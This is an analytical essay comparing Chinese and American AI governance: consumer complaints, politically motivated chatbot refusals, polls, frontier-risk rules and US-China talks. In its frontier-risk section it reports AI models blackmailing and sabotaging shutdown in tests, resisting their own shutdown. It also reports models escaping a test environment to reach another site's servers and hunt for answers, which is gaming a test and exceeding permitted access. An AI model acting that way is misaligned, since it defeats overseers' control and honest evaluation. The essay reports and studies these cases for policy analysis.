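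American juries can punish companies with large damages. The singer Tom Waits won about $2.4 million, most of it punitive damages, after Frito-Lay used an imitator in a 1988 snack advertisement. That is nearly 70 times what Yin won, although Waits was famous and a comparison across decades and countries is rough. American lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so a claimant without savings can still sue a large company. Many cases settle, however, which leaves other companies unsure what the law requires.

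The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what American legislators can copy from China. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds. Laws on fake sexual images or on advertisements that copy someone's voice are easier to defend because they target a specific harm to a person. A general duty to label misleading AI content, or a ban on chatbots that flatter adults into dependence, would probably face more serious challenges.

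States and the federal government may also disagree on how strictly to regulate AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's preference for light regulation. States that want to protect children from AI companions have broad public sympathy, but a company facing several different state laws has a reason to lobby Congress for a single, weaker federal law.

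### Political control under the name of safety

The most fundamental difference is that Chinese "safety" rules also control political speech, partly through the tests a chatbot must pass before launch. A good result under these rules therefore includes both achievements Americans might admire and restrictions the First Amendment bars their government from imposing.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, measured some of these restrictions. They asked four Chinese models, including Doubao and DeepSeek, to help with lawful, peaceful political activities. They wrote nearly identical versions of each request about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about the foreign democracy, while four American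 models refused 23% and none, respectively.

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 54% of requests to organise and 24% of requests to express support. In one example, the chatbot Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. The pattern resembles what King and colleagues found in deleted social media posts. Someone who asks for help organising other victims of a harmful app might also be refused or redirected.

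When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the difference in refusal rates between requests about China and those about a foreign country fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often avoided a request without openly refusing it, which happened in 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. The experiment can't show that regulation caused the refusals, because training data and developers' own caution may also contribute. It does show that refusal rates can't serve as a common measure of safety in both countries.

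Political control could also spread through products. If developers train these refusals into a model that anyone can download, the refusals may spread with it to other countries. That would make products more alike, but in a way most American advocates of AI safety would not welcome. Political control also gives American politicians an easy argument against useful Chinese ideas, such as reviewing companion apps before launch, because the same Chinese regulator reviews political content.

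### Aims, written rules and company practice

Much of the disagreement about whether China and the United States are converging disappears if we separate what their governments want to prevent, what their rules require and what companies do.

| Norm | Aims | Written rules | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for copied voices and faces | Close | Close in some states; no general federal right | Closer on uploaded faces; unclear on copies made from text prompts |
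| AI companions for children | Close | Partly alike; China bans virtual partners outright | Closer, but age checks are weak |
| AI companions for adults | Partly shared | Far apart on dependence | Chinese chatbots removed features that American adults can still use |
| Labels | Close | Alike on hidden marks, different on visible ones | Mixed; formats differ |
| Liability for AI output | Partly shared | Different rules, some similar reasoning | Too little evidence |

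Chinese and American rules are most likely to converge on consent, because both governments want to protect the people it serves and neither would have to change its position on political speech. A performer's complaint about a cloned voice involves one person and one product, and a company can often resolve it with a filter. If Congress passes the NO FAKES bill, the two countries' written rules will become more alike, but the possible damages will be much higher in the United States.

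Chinese and American rules on adults' dependence on AI companions are likely to remain further apart. American legislators would have to decide when emotional persuasion by a chatbot becomes a harm that the state may forbid, and courts would have to accept their answer. A large verdict could bring American practice closer to China's without a new law, because companies might limit companions for adults to avoid further lawsuits. They could just as easily keep the design and add warnings, since a warning costs less and may help them in court.

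## Whether public pressure reaches the risks of the most capable models

ByteDance took one day to stop Seedance from copying a reviewer's voice. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, also carry risks that are much harder to complain about. A model might help someone attack a power grid or design a pathogen, or it might escape its developer's control. Many people, at least in the United States, worry about these risks, but it is hard to find a developer that changed a release because of public worry.

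### Hopes and fears in the polls

More than 85% of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. Earlier editions of the Index took this comparison from the polling company Ipsos. In its 2022 report, 78% of Chinese and 35% of American respondents agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". If the question is still the same, respondents in both countries have become more positive about AI, and the gap between them is still at least 40 points.

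The wording of the Ipsos survey makes people think of chatbots and photo filters, so their answers are weak evidence of their views on cyberweapons. Ipsos also warns that its online respondents in China are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole.

The public-relations firm Edelman found a similar split in October 2025, when it polled about 1,000 people each in China and the United States. In China, 54% embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% in the United States.

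American pollsters have also asked about particular fears:

| Poll | Adults asked | Fear or demand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, published April 2025 | 5,410 | Extremely or very concerned about misuse of personal information | About 70% |
| Pew, published April 2025 | 5,410 | Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | 4,446 | Concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently | 71% |
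| YouGov, 2025 | About 1,000 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race | 43% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | Superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe, or never be built | 64% |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 | Keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slows | 80% |

Americans worry more about privacy and jobs than about extinction. The table understates the difference, because YouGov's 43% includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned and Pew's figures don't. The Future of Life Institute's question deserves some caution because the group campaigns against building superhuman AI. But Gallup's result also suggests that support for safety rules is broad.

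Polls that ask Chinese people about loss of control are harder to find. In April 2024, about 1,000 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities answered one. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, 85% wanted the government to regulate it, and half thought it would eventually be more intelligent than humans. Their main worry about AI was surveillance, followed by misinformation and then existential risk. But when they ranked threats to humanity, they put AI last. A student can consistently think that extinction is one of the worst things AI could cause and that other disasters are more likely. These students are hardly typical of China, though some will probably work in its AI companies.

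### How guarded are the Chinese answers?

Chinese respondents to online polls have reasons to be careful, partly because they can't be sure who will read their answers. The leadership promotes AI as a source of growth, censors have deleted posts about crashes involving autonomous driving, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement.

Researchers measure this kind of caution with list experiments. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one. They ask only how many statements each person agrees with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one.

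Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, used four list experiments in an online survey in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did so in list experiments.

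Neither experiment asked about AI, and criticising a chatbot is safer than criticising the Party. Even if 25 points of the 85% were pretence, 60% of Chinese respondents would still see more good than harm in AI, well above the American share. The students' answers also suggest some candour, because surveillance is an awkward main worry to admit to in China. Most of the optimism is probably real. I expect caution to distort answers more when people are asked whether the government is handling AI well.

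According to Asterisk, the numbers are also doubtful because optimism and fear can look identical in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A worker who expects to lose her job unless she masters AI will use it eagerly and may tell a pollster that it is beneficial.

### Why outrage and lawsuits stop short

Yin could play her cloned voice to a judge, but a frontier risk usually has no such claimant, because the harm hasn't happened yet and nobody knows whom it will affect. China's Civil Code lets people ask a court to remove a danger to their safety or property before any damage occurs. But a claimant would have to show that a particular model endangers her, which is hard when everyone shares the risk and each person's share is small.

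Some of the harm has already happened, but it is hard to sue over. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, reports that criminals used AI in automated attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities in 2026, and that tracing the attacks led through several countries. A resident whose water stopped would have to find out which model the attackers used and show that its developer was at fault.

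Outsiders also know little about what Chinese models can do. The CAC doesn't publish its test results, and most of the well-known evidence of dangerous behaviour concerns American models. *全球人工智能治理趋势* (姚, 江, 辛 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report, illustrates AI deception with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a test in which it faced shutdown, and OpenAI's o3, which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79% of runs. Chinese readers can learn about these results because American companies and testers published them. Publishing such results is a little risky for a developer, since other organisations can then use its models as examples of dangerous behaviour.

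Downloadable weights also limit what public pressure can achieve. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. ByteDance could restrict Seedance in a day because it ran the model on its own servers. A company that has published its weights can't recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download the full weights of their models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (周, 2026, *从技术变革到全球治理*). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic, by contrast, kept an early version of Mythos in closed testing, where it found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month, according to 姚 and colleagues. One benchmark doesn't prove that the models are equally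 dangerous. Still, two companies with strong hacking models made opposite deployment decisions, and consumer complaints don't seem to have driven either decision.

Even if victims could sue, damages wouldn't deter a company much, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth 20 billion yuan releases a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a trillion yuan of harm. The expected harm is 1 billion yuan, but the company's expected loss is at most 20 million, or 2% of that. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions also let judges excuse developers who give code away and disclose its risks.

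### Scares over agents and security flaws

Public concern does reach some of the more immediate risks. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database containing users' chats open on the internet. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. A specific, private warning about an easily fixed fault was enough, without a public outcry.

In December 2025 ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone with a Doubao agent that could operate other apps for its owner. People asked whether it was safe to let an AI act inside their bank accounts, and WeChat and other apps began blocking it. Within days ByteDance restricted the agent's use in financial apps and some games. But the companies whose apps blocked the agent compete with ByteDance and had commercial reasons to keep it out, so users' fears only partly explain the restrictions.

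A few months later, many Chinese users installed OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can control a computer. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database in February 2026 that badly configured copies were open to attack, and Bloomberg reported in March that officials had told state agencies and banks to restrict it. Because the agent came from abroad, officials could limit who installed it but had no Chinese developer to summon.

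The incident closest to a frontier risk happened in the United States. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment during a hacking evaluation, reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently looking for the test's answers. 钟 (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, described loss of control as a real risk and called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and records of what they do. American teenagers' deaths similarly helped put AI companions on the CAC's agenda, but Chinese parents could easily imagine their own child with a chatbot, while a break-in at Hugging Face mostly alarms specialists.

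### What presses on Chinese developers

Most of the pressure to address these risks comes from China's leadership. According to People's Court Daily, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures against loss of control must improve. 青原 went further in a November essay, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, that AI could develop unintended goals during an intelligence explosion (a burst of rapid self-improvement), and that it might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

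The passage is one sentence in a long essay, much of which is about American export controls and poorer countries' access to AI. But developers in China read such essays for signs of what officials will ask for next, and a sentence in *Qiushi* makes it safer for a company's safety staff to raise the subject.

The second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of human control and the spread of knowledge useful for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as addiction to AI companions. The framework is guidance and sets no penalties for companies that ignore it.

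In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the models. The commitments don't set a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

In July 2025 the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework to try to define such levels. It sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger precautions, and "red lines", which no model should cross. They tested then-recent Chinese and American models and found none over a red line, although most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. Those models are now well over a year old, so the result does not show whether GLM-5.3 crosses a red line.

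Binding law is still mostly at the planning stage. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but sets no test for frontier models. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). I wouldn't read too much into the timetable, since 姚 and colleagues observed in July that both China and the United States tend to avoid legislating early so that they don't constrain their own industries.

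Ordinary users play almost no visible part in this. Scientists, security officials and accidents abroad seem to have put frontier risks on the agenda. That fits the theory that leaders follow their own aims more closely than it fits any theory that explains their decisions by public complaints. It is also hard to identify a release that these documents stopped. Kimi K3 came out in the same month as Xi's speech, and DeepSeek released the final version of V4 Pro a month later.

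### What presses on American developers

American rules on frontier models have more force than China's, and public opinion could influence them more easily because campaign groups can openly lobby elected legislators. California's governor vetoed one frontier-safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control.

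| Pressure | What it asks of a frontier developer | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| China's Safety Governance Framework | Follow guidance on testing and monitoring | No penalty |
| Chinese companies' 2024 commitments | Keep a safety team and test models | Embarrassment, perhaps official displeasure |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
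| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December | Voluntary |
| FTC inquiry, 2026 | Hand over documents and testify | Court orders; possible action over unfair or deceptive practices |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York terms, and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the accord's deadline. Six companies have agreed to the accord's measures: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

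An injured member of the public can't sue under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because both leave enforcement to state officials. American legislators have let individuals sue over AI companions but left enforcement of frontier safety rules to the government, much as China does. The fines are small for companies as large as OpenAI. A $1 million penalty would hurt it less than publicity about what it had failed to report.

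The FTC's inquiry is the most direct link between consumer protection and frontier AI risk in the United States or China. The commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it needs no new law on frontier models to treat a company's safety claims as deceptive if there is contrary evidence in the company's own records. Axios reported in October that Anthropic had told investors the inquiry could change how it designs its models. China's market regulator has similar powers over false advertising and could use them in the same way.

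### Talks between the governments

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to new talks on AI safety. In it, former American officials argue that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for Americans to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say little.

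On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while China's State Council called it "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

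Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would matter more than the alerts, which come after something has gone wrong, because they could influence a release. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, they still described the problem differently. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

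The next day Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview he said American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's report on the meeting includes Xi's remark about human control but no military agreement. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

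As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would habits formed on consumer harms carry over?

The optimistic argument is that regulators and companies can build on systems they already have. Chinese officials could add questions about malware and pathogens to the tests that chatbots must already pass before launch. A company that records complaints about fake images can use a similar system to record strange behaviour by its AI agents. On this view, consumer disputes give regulators and companies practice with small failures before a large one comes.

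The US FTC's inquiry lends this some support because it applies an old consumer power to new kinds of incident. Shared methods could also help. 姚 and colleagues think technical work on testing and incident reporting is a promising area for countries to cooperate on because it is less politically sensitive than most alternatives.

The pessimistic argument is mainly that holding back a frontier model can hurt a company much more than the cheap consumer fixes that Chinese companies made quickly. The company can lose months of sales and its place in the AI race, which officials in Beijing and Washington regard as a national interest. A regulator that readily makes ByteDance label its videos may be much less willing to make Zhipu delay a model that has just outperformed an American one.

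The most effective complaints against polluting factories cited public pollution readings. Secrecy leaves the public with no comparable figure to cite about AI models. A developer can't safely publish all the information its model can provide about making pathogens, and neither government wants its rival to learn where its models are weak. Independent testers with access to the models could provide a partial substitute if companies and governments let them publish their conclusions.

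Rivalry also changes what people learn from accidents. 钟 used the Hugging Face break-in to argue that the American approach pays too little attention to safety, and Bessent used attacks carried out with Chinese models to argue for an American lead. Both may have a point, but neither concluded that his own country's companies should slow down. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (是说新语, 2026), a follow-up on *Qiushi*'s website, proposes that countries begin with easier subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Those projects might build trust, but they would leave frontier model testing for later.

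Some of the habits may also be wrong for the most capable models. Chinese developers have a lot of practice making chatbots refuse political questions, but a model that reliably refuses them can still help someone write malware. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. Companies on both sides have learned to act after someone complains, which may be too late for the worst frontier risks.

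My guess is that testing and incident reporting will carry over fairly well, because they demand little of companies and officials already know how to ask for them. Companies probably won't hold back releases unless a serious accident in China means that doing so does them less harm than carrying on. The clearest evidence that I'm wrong about releases would be a Chinese company withholding a model's weights after an alarming test result, or giving them first to people who can fix the vulnerabilities. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights despite the model's hacking score, although it may have tested the model privately and decided the risk was acceptable.
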